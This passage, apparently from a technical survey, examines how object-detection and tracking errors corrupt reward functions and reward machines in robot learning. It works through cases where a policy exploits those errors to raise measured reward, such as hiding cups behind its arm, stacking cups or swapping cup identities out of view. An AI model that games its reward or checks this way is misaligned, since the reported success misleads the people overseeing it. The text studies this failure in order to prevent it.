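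Tracking errors also become more common the longer an object is out of sight. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a robot system that follows a particular object, such as the user's own cup. After the cup had been completely hidden for up to 4.0 seconds on one platform, or 2.4 seconds on another, the tracker found the right object again more than 95% of the time. After 8 seconds on the first platform, it did so about two-thirds of the time. In the failure cases of *RoboTrack* (2026), which follows single points on objects, the trackers lost a point when the object moved quickly, turned, or went behind a hand or gripper, all of which a robot causes during normal work.

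Even a single frame can be matched to known objects in many ways, which Wong, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez counted in *Data Association for Semantic World Modeling from Partial Views*. Each detection may be a false alarm, a new object or one of the known objects, and no two detections may belong to the same known object. Suppose the module has already recorded the three cups and the next frame contains four detections, one of them a reflection. No detection matches a known cup in 16 of the possible explanations, one does in 96, two do in 144 and three do in 48. The object table records only one of these 304 explanations.

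### Errors crossed with reward forms

The table below uses six simple rewards from the cup scene. "High" means the error can push the implemented reward above the intended one, "low" means the error can push it below, and a dash means the error has no direct effect.

| Error | Existence: some red cup is in the bin | Absence: no red cup is on the table | Count: number of red cups in the bin | All: every red cup is in the bin | Relation: a red cup is near a blue one | Same object: penalty if the blue cup has moved |
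|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | low | high | low | high | low | high |
| Phantom detection | high | low | high | low | high | – |
| Lost track | – | – | high, if the count runs over time | – | – | high |
| Identity switch | – | – | – | – | – | either |
| Merge | – | – | low | high | low | either |
| Split | – | – | high | low | high | either |
| Wrong class or attribute | either | either | either | either | either | either |
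| Unfamiliar object | either | either | either | either | either | either |

The first two rows are opposites because extra entries in the object table make "some" easier to satisfy and "none" harder. A wrong label acts as a missed detection for the true class and a phantom detection for the false one. If the module mislabels a red cup as blue, it counts one red cup too few and one blue cup too many.

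The cup reward subtracts the number of red cups on the table, so for that term the effects listed under "count" are reversed. If two of those cups are merged into one, the reward is too high.

### Rewards for absence and for "all"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the best-known example of an absence reward going wrong, an imagined office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot could earn that reward by closing its eyes or by covering a mess with something opaque. The designer wants a clean office, but the program can only check whether messes appear in the camera image, and the robot controls the camera.

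Amodei and colleagues call this a problem of partially observed goals. They point out that, in theory, some reward computed from the robot's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but it usually involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice. For the cups, that reward would have to take into account that cup-22 stood on the table before the arm swung in front of it, that nothing has carried it away since, and how likely each of its possible positions is now.

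Common software has the same weakness, even when the robot isn't trying to exploit it. Peddi, Saurabh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Spatio-Temporal World Scene Graph Generation from Monocular Videos* that existing methods for turning video into a graph of objects and relations drop an object as soon as it is hidden or leaves the frame. If a reward for an empty table were computed from such a graph, it would rise whenever the camera turned away.

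Detectors miss some objects that are in full view. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a test that inserted generated objects at random places in photographs of roads. The detector Grounding DINO tended to miss objects in particular areas of a photograph. In one photograph it rarely found objects in the lower right corner, while in other scenes it never missed an object in certain areas. *DASH* (2025) reports that the errors of another detector, OWLv2, came mostly from a few categories, and that it missed some pots and taps that were plainly visible. If misses cluster by location on the robot's table too, the robot can increase an absence reward by pushing a cup into a corner where the detector tends to miss objects.

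"Every red cup is in the bin" looks like a positive demand, but it is also an absence reward:

for every x: red(x) → in(x, bin)

is equivalent to

there is no x with red(x) and not in(x, bin).

If the module misses a red cup outside the bin, it removes the counterexample to the statement "every red cup is in the bin." If it detects no red cups, the statement counts as true because nothing contradicts it, just as Python's `all` returns True for an empty list. A programmer can require at least one red cup, but the reward will still be too high if the module detects one cup in the bin and misses another outside it.

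False success is most likely near the end of the job, when few cups remain. If the module misses each cup independently with probability 0.1, the chance of missing every cup is 0.001 when three remain and 0.1 when one remains. If an arm hides several cups at once, the errors are no longer independent, and the chance of missing all three can be far higher.

A merge can also produce false success. Suppose one red cup is in the bin and another leans against the outside. If the module puts one box around both and the box's centre falls inside the bin, the module reports that every red cup is in the bin.

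In the three-cup scene, stacking the two red cups raises the reward from −2 to −1, just as hiding one does, if the module then detects them as a single cup. This error is realistic, because when Mininger and Laird used blocks of only two colours, their software often segmented a stack of one colour as a single object. The intended reward stays at −2 because the robot has tidied nothing, assuming the designer still counts a stacked cup as being on the table.

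The cup formula limits what the robot can gain by hiding cups. Hiding both red cups brings the reward to 0, the same as binning one and leaving the other on the table, but the robot can get +2 only if the module reports two red cups in the bin. If the reward were only the negative term, −(red cups on the table), hiding both cups would earn the maximum.

### Rewards for existence

A reward for "some red cup is in the bin" has the opposite weakness. A single false detection in the bin is enough to earn the robot a false success. If the detector misses a cup that is really there, the robot loses a point it has earned. The toy-search reward of Hu and colleagues was mostly of this type.

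How often a detector reports phantom objects depends heavily on the model. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that accept object names as text. The intended use is a drone searching a forest for a missing person and clues such as a dropped jacket. They ran the detectors on 4,400 forest images with no person in them, though most contained belongings. The text query named a person and five kinds of belongings, and the confidence cutoff was 0.25.

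Grounding DINO reported a person in 27% of these images and OmDet-Turbo in 43%. GLIP reported people in every image, about 21 of them on average. OWLv2 reported none, but at a cutoff of 0.5 the same version also missed every real person in the test set. Confidence scores are not comparable across detectors, so copying a cutoff from one detector to another can turn a reward that is always given into one that is never given.

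A reward for a relation between two objects requires detecting both, so missing either one is enough to withhold it. The reward can also be given wrongly if the perception module splits one object into two. For example, a robot that earns a point for bringing a red object near a blue one could hold up a red cup with a broad blue band. If the module splits the cup into a red object and a blue object, the two are touching, so the robot earns the point.

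Attempts to repair splits can damage another relation, being in the bin. When a new object's box lies largely inside the box of a known object, Mininger and Laird's agent treats the new object as a fragment and merges the two. This rule would merge a milk carton with the refrigerator it is in, so the agent exempts objects it knows to be containers. If the bin were not exempt, a red cup that reappeared there under a new name would be merged into the bin, and the robot would lose the point it had earned.

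### Counts and fresh identities

A count at one moment goes up when the module splits an object and down when it merges two. A lost track does not affect this count, because the cup still has exactly one row even if its name changes. A lost track does affect a count over time.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to get credit even for cups that someone later takes out of the bin, and so rewards the number of different identities that have ever entered it. The robot lowers a red cup into the bin, lifts it out hidden behind its arm, and lowers it in again. If the perception module loses track of the cup each time and assigns it a new identity, dipping one cup in five times earns a reward of 5 instead of the intended 1.

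In *Bring My Cup!*, the tracker failed to find the right object again in about a third of cases after the object had been out of sight for 8 seconds. If every such failure produced a new name, a robot that hid the cup for 8 seconds before each dip would gain an extra point about once in three dips. Anchors that decay quickly would make this easier.

The trick requires a perception error, unlike a simpler flaw that Amodei and colleagues describe. They suggest that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make new messes to clean. Those messes are real, so a perfect camera would not prevent this. Similarly, a formula that counted entries into the bin, rather than the identities that entered, would reward five dips even if the module never lost track of the cup.

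### The same object over time

The blue cup's penalty depends on the history of cup-23, which a lost track can erase. If the blue cup reappears as cup-24, the program may take its new position as the starting position, which removes the penalty. A missed detection also removes the penalty if the program finds no row for cup-23 and treats missing data as no movement.

An identity switch can give one object another object's stored colour. Suppose the module reads each object's colour once and stores it with the object's track. While the arm blocks the camera's view, the robot pushes cup-22, a red cup, into the place of cup-23, a blue cup, and picks up the blue cup. When the view clears, the module detects a cup where cup-23 stood and continues that track. It then matches the cup in the gripper to the remaining track, cup-22, so the blue cup now counts as red.

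The robot drops the blue cup into the bin. The program counts one red cup in the bin and one on the table, finds cup-23 at its starting position and returns 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. It has added 1 for the blue cup and omitted the penalty for moving it. In reality there are no red cups in the bin and two on the table, and the blue cup has moved, so the intended reward is 0 − 2 − 5 = −7.

Reading the colour again in every frame would remove the gain. The program would detect a blue cup in the bin and two red cups on the table, and return −2. The penalty would still be missing, because the name cup-23 now belongs to the red cup in the blue cup's old place.

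Identity switches are hard to detect after they happen. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) calls a switch to a similar-looking object the hardest failure to detect in the tracker SAM 3, because the current frame looks normal and the mistake shows only when compared with a stored example of the target. Switches are rare in ordinary video, so the researchers had to add 5,036 constructed look-alike examples to 2,405 natural ones to train a system to recognise them. A test on ordinary video may therefore contain too few switches to show how a module handles them, while a robot handling identical cups can create the conditions for them all day.

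One switch can also lead to others. Ju, Zhao and Namiki (2026) note in *FC-Track* that a wrong match can carry forward through later frames. *SAMOFT* (2026) shows this in videos of dancers, where heavy overlap caused a cascade of switches in the baseline tracker. In the cup scene, the module may compare later detections with an appearance it recorded from the wrong cup.

The name can also be attached to the wrong object from the first frame. *ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 125 objects in 42 tabletop scenes. A simple program that took the first image region matching the object's class name chose correctly for 61% of the objects and made at least one mistake in 28 of the scenes. This figure overstates how well the program distinguishes objects, because 61 objects had no competitor and counted as correct automatically. Of the 64 objects with a competitor, the program got about 15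 right. Among objects that shared both class and colour with another, such as cup-21 and cup-22, it was right 29% of the time. A language model that also used appearance and spatial relations, such as "left of", matched all 125 correctly. It matched objects only in still images, so the result does not show whether it could keep the names correct once the objects moved.

### Objects the module never learned

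Suppose someone leaves a stapler, a red measuring jug and a phone on the table. The designer, and perhaps whoever trained the detector, had only cups in mind.

A closed-set detector is trained to find objects from a fixed list of classes and to treat everything else as background. It can therefore miss an unfamiliar object or mislabel it as one of the known classes.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured both in *FindMeIfYouCan*. They ran detectors trained on everyday classes or driving scenes on images containing only objects from other classes. They sorted the images by how closely these objects resembled the training classes. For a detector trained on dogs and cats, for example, a fox is near. They also ran each detector with methods meant to flag doubtful detections as unknown.

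These methods correctly identified about 14% of the near objects. Of the least similar objects, most methods identified about 3% and the better ones about 9%. The detectors missed most of the rest. They misclassified near objects as a known class more often than distant objects, so the red measuring jug is the most likely to be labeled a "red cup", and the stapler is the most likely to go undetected. These shares depend on the detector's confidence cutoff, because a lower cutoff would give the methods more candidates to flag.

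Detectors built to report unknown objects do better. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) compared several on 890 photographs with 1,853 objects outside the 80 known classes. Their own detector did best, finding 39.2% of these objects on a strict measure that averages over increasingly demanding standards for how well the box must fit. It still left most of the unfamiliar objects out of the table.

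A reward designer also needs to know how often a detector labels unknown objects as known classes. In the same comparison, two older detectors, PROB and HYP-OW, found almost the same share of unknown objects (37.6% and 37.5%), but PROB made this error 1,855 times and HYP-OW 881 times. The new detector made it 308 times. Another detector, CAT, made it 4,131 times, which is more than twice the number of unknown objects, so the count must include repeated detections of the same object. When a reward depends on whether an object is present or how many there are, each wrong label could produce a false success.

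Ignoring an object also corrupts other parts of the reward formula. If the program ignores a stapler, "No objects on the table" evaluates to true while the stapler is still there. A penalty for disturbing other objects doesn't cover the stapler either, because the program has no starting position for it, so the robot can sweep it to the floor without penalty.

### Detectors that accept any name

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of object classes. The designer types "red cup" or "stapler", and the detector looks for objects that match the words. But it may accept a poor match, especially if the query includes no better name for that object.

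Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the query. When they asked only for a person, 74% of Grounding DINO's false person detections and 63% of OmDet-Turbo's were on jackets, bags and other annotated belongings. They then fine-tuned the detectors on forest images and again compared this query with one that also named the belongings. Adding the names reduced Grounding DINO's false person detections from about 5,170 to 300, GLIP's from 27,900 to 3,170 and OmDet-Turbo's from 3,790 to 1,375.

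A natural explanation is that the detector labels a jacket "person" when it has no "clothes" label to use. Kim and colleagues regard this as consistent with their results but not established. Adding names did not help GLIP before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it reduced GLIP's false "person" detections by about 25,000, but only about 4,000 of those were on belongings, so the added names must also have changed how the detector treated the background.

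Adding object names to a query can also make a detector miss objects. With one longer query and a cutoff of 0.5, OmDet-Turbo before fine-tuning missed 36% of the real people it had found when the query named only a person. OWLv2 scores each name separately, and its detections of people barely changed whatever else the query contained.

*The Cost of Omission* (2026) reports a related effect on general accuracy. When a query left out objects that were present in the image, detectors got worse at finding the objects it named. Adding the missing names recovered 12.43 points on a standard accuracy score for one detector, while adding the same number of names of absent objects barely helped.

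The wording of the query also affects detection. When Kim and colleagues replaced "person" with "hiker", GLIP's accuracy score for people before fine-tuning fell from 56.8 to 22.2, while other detectors' scores hardly changed. The wording is therefore part of the labelling function L̂. If a designer asks only for "red cup", the module may count the red measuring jug. Adding "measuring jug" to the query may prevent this, but the designer has to expect one, and the longer query may change how well the module finds the cups.

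### When the formula has no correct value

Every error so far has been a difference between the module's output and the truth, but some unfamiliar objects have no agreed truth to compare the output with.

In a picture of soup, it is unclear whether the vegetables and pieces of meat are separate objects, so Zhang and colleagues argued that such pictures should not be used for evaluation. The earlier version of their dataset listed 433 unknown objects in 897 photographs, and the relabelled version listed 1,853 in 890. Many of the additions were objects that the earlier labels had missed, such as traffic cones. A reward for "the number of objects on the table" would be affected by both missed objects and uncertainty about what counts as an object, and only the missed objects have an obvious correction.

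The measuring jug raises the same difficulty for red(x) and cup(x). It is red and has a handle, and people can drink from it. If the designer never decided whether such things belong in the bin, the labelling function L has no settled value for the jug, so the intended reward R* doesn't either.

Everyone agrees that the object is a phone, but the cup formula has no term for phones, so binning it changes the reward by 0. The reward is 0 because the term is missing, not because anyone judged phones worthless. Amodei and colleagues give a similar example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, because the phones probably belong to someone.

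One response is to treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete description. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a method that infers the true reward from the stated one and makes the agent act cautiously where the stated reward is ambiguous. The method, which *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls inverse reward design, had shown promising results on toy problems. It requires the agent to notice that its situation is unusual, which the agent can't do if the detector has ignored the phone or labelled the jug "red cup" with high confidence.

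A better detector would solve that part of the problem. But even if it identified a red measuring jug and a phone with certainty and gave their exact positions, someone would still have to decide whether the jug goes in the bin.

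## What happens when the reward must remember a sequence of events?

A falsely detected cup in one camera frame changes the cup reward for that frame only, because the program recomputes the reward from a new object table each frame. But a reward machine keeps a state from one step to the next, so one false event can change every later reward.

In the coffee task, the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the labelling function outputs the coffee label, and it gives a reward of 1 if the agent then reaches the office. Suppose the detector mistakes a tea urn for the coffee machine at step 12. The reward machine moves to u₁, and the agent can now get the reward by walking to the office empty-handed. Later frames cannot correct the error because there is no transition from u₁ back to u₀. A missed event can have an equally lasting effect. If the robot's arm hides a cup dropping into the bin,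 a reward machine that needs the event "a cup enters the bin" stays in the same state until the robot takes the cup out and drops it in again.

If a detector has an independent chance p of reporting a false event at each step, the chance of at least one false event in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 200, this is about 87%. Reducing it to 5% over the same 200 steps would require a rate of about one false event per 3,900 steps.

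But camera errors are often not independent. Suppose a red measuring jug is on the table in 1% of episodes, and the detector calls it a red cup in every frame but makes no other mistakes. The average error rate per frame is still 1%, but now only 1% of episodes contain a false event, which occurs in all 200 frames. Requiring three detections in a row would remove nearly all the independent errors but none of the jug errors.

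### Acting without knowing the machine's state

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied an agent that knows the reward machine but can't be sure which state the machine is in. Li and colleagues' 2024 paper with the gold-mining robot developed the framework further. The true labelling function drives the machine and determines the reward, but the agent has only its history h (its past observations and actions) and an abstraction model M that estimates from h which events have occurred.

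They prove that this setting is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Here the full state is the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the world and u is the state of the machine. The mining robot can observe which cell it occupies, but not whether the machine has registered gold.

A second theorem is that replacing one abstraction model with another does not change the optimal behaviour. The model computes its output from a history the agent already has, so it adds no information. A good model only makes the optimal behaviour easier to learn.

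The 2024 paper compares three ways to estimate the machine's state:

- Naive: accept whatever events M reports and run the machine on them, so that û_t = δ(û_{t−1}, M(h_t)), where δ is the machine's transition function.
- Independent Belief Updating (IBU): keep a probability for every machine state and update all of them at each step.
- Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM): train a model, such as a recurrent neural network, to predict the probabilities of the machine's states directly from the whole history.

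The update formula for IBU is:

ũ_t(u) = Σ 1[δ(u′, σ) = u] · ũ_{t−1}(u′) · M(h_t)(σ), summed over all previous states u′ and all possible sets of events σ

The bracket equals 1 if the events σ take the machine from u′ to u, and 0 otherwise. Each term multiplies the probability of having been in u′ by the probability that M gives to σ.

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if some ideal abstraction model would make it produce the correct probabilities for every history:

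| Method | What M predicts | Consistent if the agent sees the full state of the world | Consistent if it sees only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One set of events | Yes | No |
| IBU | Probabilities of sets of events | Yes | No |
| TDM | Probabilities of machine states | Yes | Yes |

The counterexamples for both failures amount to a hidden coin that shows the same side for the whole episode. The machine moves to u₁ if the coin shows heads. Before the agent has seen the coin, the correct probability of u₁ is 0.5, which Naive cannot express because it always commits to one state. IBU can express it, but if the agent then sees tails, the correct probability drops to 0. IBU's stays at 0.5 because it has already moved half of its probability to u₁ and the machine has no transition back.

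### Five digs at the same cell

The mining robot, which must deliver gold to a depot, gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of holding gold. Under IBU, the probability of having found gold after k digs there is 1 − 0.4ᵏ:

| Digs at the cell | Naive | IBU | TDM | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0 |

Every dig at a cell brings up the same mineral, so digging again adds no evidence and 0.6 remains the right estimate. IBU treats the five digs as separate chances. That would be reasonable for digs at different cells if the robot's errors about those cells were unrelated.

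In the 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues could adjust how wrong the robot's estimates were. Independent updating did poorly overall, and its agents usually dug repeatedly in one square. Naive, which the 2022 paper calls thresholding, worked when errors were small but failed once an error pushed the estimate for a square across the 0.5 cutoff. A repaired version of independent updating, which counted each square only once, was much more robust. But it needs a list of squares to track, which is hard to make from camera images because a robot's camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice.

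The 2024 experiments also used three larger environments, two of which, Traffic Light and Kitchen, came from the 2022 paper. In Traffic Light, a car fetches a package and drives home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house, and it can't see the kitchen from the hall. In Colour Matching, a robot car must touch the pillar whose colour it has been told. Li and colleagues trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each environment, which came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They observed the following:

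| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs at the nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly at the same cells | Digs at several cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

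The reversing car exploits the cutoff. The light is red less than half the time, so when the car can't see it, Naive always outputs that the car has not run a red light.

In Kitchen, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done from the start. IBU applies that chance again at every step, so after t steps in the hall it gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of being done. After ten steps this is 98% per chore and about 95% for all three, while the true chance that all three are done is still 1 in 27. Naive succeeds here by luck, because it treats each chore with a probability below one half as not done, and this sends the robot into the kitchen.

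More data would not have fixed these failures. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the abstraction models on new experience while the policy learned. In Colour Matching, the models' predictions were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the policies learned to reduce this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar.

Across eight runs per environment, TDM learned about as fast and scored about as well as an agent with access to the true labels. A recurrent network that had to remember the past without the machine's structure made little progress. TDM's weakness is that it needs training examples labelled with the true machine state, and some transitions may be too rare to provide many.

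### Learning the machine from noisy events

Someone had to write the machines in those experiments by hand. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, learns the machine itself from noisy events while the policy is training. It repeats these steps:

1. Bayes' rule turns each sensor report into a probability that the event occurred, such as the 0.65 in the earlier coffee example.
2. For each episode, the program draws ten definite versions of what may have happened. An event with probability 0.9 appears in about nine of them.
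3. ILASP, a system that searches for short sets of logical rules, proposes a machine. Each candidate's score is the length of its rules plus a penalty for every example it fails to fit, and the lowest score wins. This lets ILASP ignore a rare sequence that probably came from a sensor error.
4. The policy trains on the new machine, using IBU to estimate the machine's state.
5. At the end of each episode, the program compares its belief with the true outcome, which is success, failure or unfinished. It computes −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to that outcome. If the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a q of about 0.55, ILASP looks for a better machine. If it finds one, the policy starts again from scratch.

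As the policy improves, its episodes become more alike, so in the third step ILASP might discard a valid but rare route as noise. To reduce this risk, the program also gives ILASP examples generated from the previous machine. On the hardest ball-touching task, these examples made learning much faster.

The policy's reward at each step is the increase in the probability that the machine has reached its accepting state, minus the increase in the probability that it has reached its rejecting state. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for progress. Each machine state has a potential Φ, equal to the number of states minus the number of transitions still needed to finish. The extra reward is γ · Φ̃(new) − Φ̃(old), where Φ̃ is the average potential under the current belief and γ is the discount factor.

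In the paper's example, u₀ and u₁ have potential 3, the accepting state has potential 4, and γ = 0.9. If the belief moves from certainty in u₀ to an even split between u₁ and the accepting state, shaping adds 0.9 · 3.5 − 3 = 0.15 to the reward. Shaping sped up learning on the coffee task and slightly raised the final scores.

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with agents given a correct handcrafted machine. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event could be wrong, and it was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. On two of the three office tasks, Prob-IRM matched the handcrafted machine at every noise level, though it took longer to learn. On the third, which required visits to four places in order, it fell short at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. It also came close to the handcrafted machine on three tasks in which the agent touches moving coloured balls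 in a required order.

A recurrent network without a machine did not reliably solve any of the office tasks. It learned two of the ball tasks slowly and made no progress on the third. An older method, which learns machines but assumes perfect labels, solved the office tasks when the sensors were perfect but did worse when they were noisy.

With sensors at 80% accuracy, performance was good for sequences of up to three places, but began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each of five reports is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only about a third of the time, so ILASP gets few clean examples of success. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) found a similar limit for an earlier version of the method. When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, training was practical only if their accuracy was at least about 75%.

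Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers recognised the decorations and the office poorly, with average F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.72. (F1 combines false and missed detections into one score, where 1 is perfect.) Neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached full performance. This test is closer to conditions on a real robot than the others, because a fixed classifier makes the same mistake each time it receives the same input.

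### When the noisy labels set the payment

Li and colleagues train their agents on true rewards. A mining robot that digs five times at the pyrite cell and drives to the depot has a mistaken belief, but it receives a reward of 0, so training can discourage the trip. If the robot's reward came from its own detector, as the cup robot's does, it would receive 1 for delivering pyrite under the Naive method.

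Here the agent is no longer unsure of its progress, because reward depends only on the state that the program has computed, and the agent can be given that state exactly. The theorem that the choice of abstraction model doesn't change optimal behaviour also no longer applies. If the model labels the pyrite cell as gold and that cell is closer than the real gold, delivering pyrite is the optimal policy. TDM doesn't solve this problem, because it learns from true machine states. Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work.

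Prob-IRM lies between the two cases. It computes the policy's reward from noisy beliefs, so the reward can be wrong, but it still uses the true outcome to end episodes and detect bad reward machines. In the coffee example, only one of the 108 cells is the office, so a report from an office sensor with 0.99 sensitivity and specificity justifies a belief of only 0.48 that the agent is there. If the agent certainly has the coffee and the sensor correctly reports the office, the episode ends with a reward of 0.48, ignoring shaping.

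Suppose the sensor also responds to a meeting room that resembles the office. The first report there also gives the agent a reward of 0.48, but the episode continues because the task is not done. If the agent stays for another step, a second report raises the belief to 0.73 and adds 0.25 to the reward, so the agent receives more in the meeting room than in the office.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their update counts repeated evidence as new. In their example, an agent that stays at the coffee machine for two more steps raises its belief from 0.65 to 0.96. They report that this has little practical effect, but the sensors in their main experiments made random errors, not consistent errors in one place.

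One of their tests does show false belief building up. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the correct handcrafted machine did worse than the learned one. In the handcrafted machine, a little probability moved into the accepting state at every step. The program ends an episode once the accepting and rejecting states together hold at least half the probability, so episodes stopped before the agent had finished. Probability reached the accepting state more slowly in the learned machine.

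ILASP could find that machine because the program had accurate information about which episodes had succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. The cup robot has no supervisor, so if a false event moves its machine to "done", nothing shows that this is an error.

### When the robot learns what the symbols mean

A learned reward machine can fit every episode and still be wrong. Parac and colleagues point out that if the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, Prob-IRM may learn a reward machine that requires only reaching the office, even if the task also requires visiting the coffee machine. The same problem arises when the reward machine is known and the agent must learn what its symbols mean.

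Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, gave an agent a reward machine but no labelling function. A neural network assigns each image a probability for every symbol, and the machine turns these into predicted rewards. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the rewards the agent has received, so nobody has to label an image as "pickaxe" or "lava".

Their example is a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell, where the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Suppose the network has swapped two symbols, so that it labels the pickaxe "lava" and the lava "pickaxe":

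| Cells visited | True reward machine | Labels after the swap | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickaxe, door | Not finished | lava, door | Not finished |
| pickaxe, lava, door | Finished | lava, pickaxe, door | Finished |
| door, gem, lava | Not finished | door, gem, pickaxe | Not finished |

No further episode of this task can reveal the swap, because the order of visits doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three cells. The gem and the empty cells never affect the reward, so each of the two can have either of the two remaining names. That makes 24 labellings that predict every reward correctly, only one of which is intended.

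The other 23 are known as reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong meanings that still give right answers. Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it survives even when the data contain every possible observation. Their algorithm lists all the unremovable shortcuts for a given task, about a thousand times faster than baseline methods, so a designer can check for them before training.

The swap does no harm until someone reuses the symbols in a new task. Told to "fetch the pickaxe and avoid the lava", the agent would walk into the lava and avoid the pickaxe. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The car can learn to apply "red light" to both and still stop every time. But if a new rule lets it proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the street, the car could mistake a pedestrian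 for a red light and drive at them.

Training on many tasks at once leaves fewer ways to label the symbols that still fit the rewards. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one network to recognise symbols and one policy to follow many instructions written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "avoid lava until you reach the door". The agent received 1 for fulfilling an instruction, −1 for making it impossible to fulfil, and 0 otherwise. A network that swaps pickaxe and lava can fit the any-order task, but it mispredicts the reward when an instruction forbids lava. In a grid world and a continuous navigation task, the agents did nearly as well as agents given the true labelling function, including on instructions not used in training.

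*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) instead learns the machine along with the symbols. Nothing then fixes which name each symbol gets, because swapping two symbols in both the network and the machine leaves every predicted reward unchanged.

Pannacci and colleagues used rewards from the true labelling function. If the rewards came from a fallible detector, the network would learn the detector's labelling instead. For example, if the detector labelled one kind of pyrite as gold and the agent was rewarded for it, the network would learn to label that pyrite as gold too. Fitting the rewards better would make the network reproduce the mistake more closely.

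## Why does optimization find perception errors?

Training can teach a policy to exploit a detector's mistakes only if those mistakes depend on something the policy controls. If the detector fails at random, the policy has no pattern to learn.

To see why, take a reward of 1 if every red cup is in the bin at the end of an episode, and 0 otherwise. After a failed episode the detector reports success with probability a, and after a successful one it reports failure with probability b. If a and b stay the same whatever the robot does, a policy that succeeds with probability p earns on average:

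p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 1% and b = 10%, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.544 per episode, and one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.722. Both rewards differ from the true success rates, but the better policy still gets more, as it does whenever a + b is below 1. The noise only slows training, because it takes more episodes to tell two similar policies apart.

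If the perception error depends on where the robot holds its arm, a worse policy can earn more reward than a better one, and running more episodes only makes the wrong ranking more certain. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes this problem from noisy rewards, which most learning methods tolerate, because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one.

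In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions avoid this only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. A detector with constant a and b passes because it leaves the ranking unchanged. An error tied to particular situations will usually fail. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum over the situations it visits, so changing how often it visits each one can raise the measured reward while lowering the true reward. However, two reward functions can be hackable even if training never reaches the policies on which they disagree.

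### How false successes fill the training data

Early in training, a robot rarely succeeds, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false rewards. Assume that the detector recognises every real success and also reports success after 1% of failures. For 10,000 attempts:

| Real success rate | Real successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
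| 2% | 200 | 98 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 100 | 91% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The effect of the false rewards on the policy depends on whether they have anything in common. If the 100 rewarded failures in the last row are unrelated, they push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out, while the ten real successes reinforce one another. If most of the failures happened because the arm was in front of the camera, they also reinforce one another, and rewarded failures outnumber real successes ten to one.

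Robots that learn from their own recorded attempts face the same problem. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) describes how a robot's automatic success check can put a failed episode into the training set as a positive example. To study such episodes, the researchers ran a scripted controller in a simulator, disturbed the scene so that the robot missed, and kept only the episodes that the robot had marked as successful. They did not create false successes by changing labels, because a program trained to find them would learn the relabeling rule instead of the signs of a real failure.

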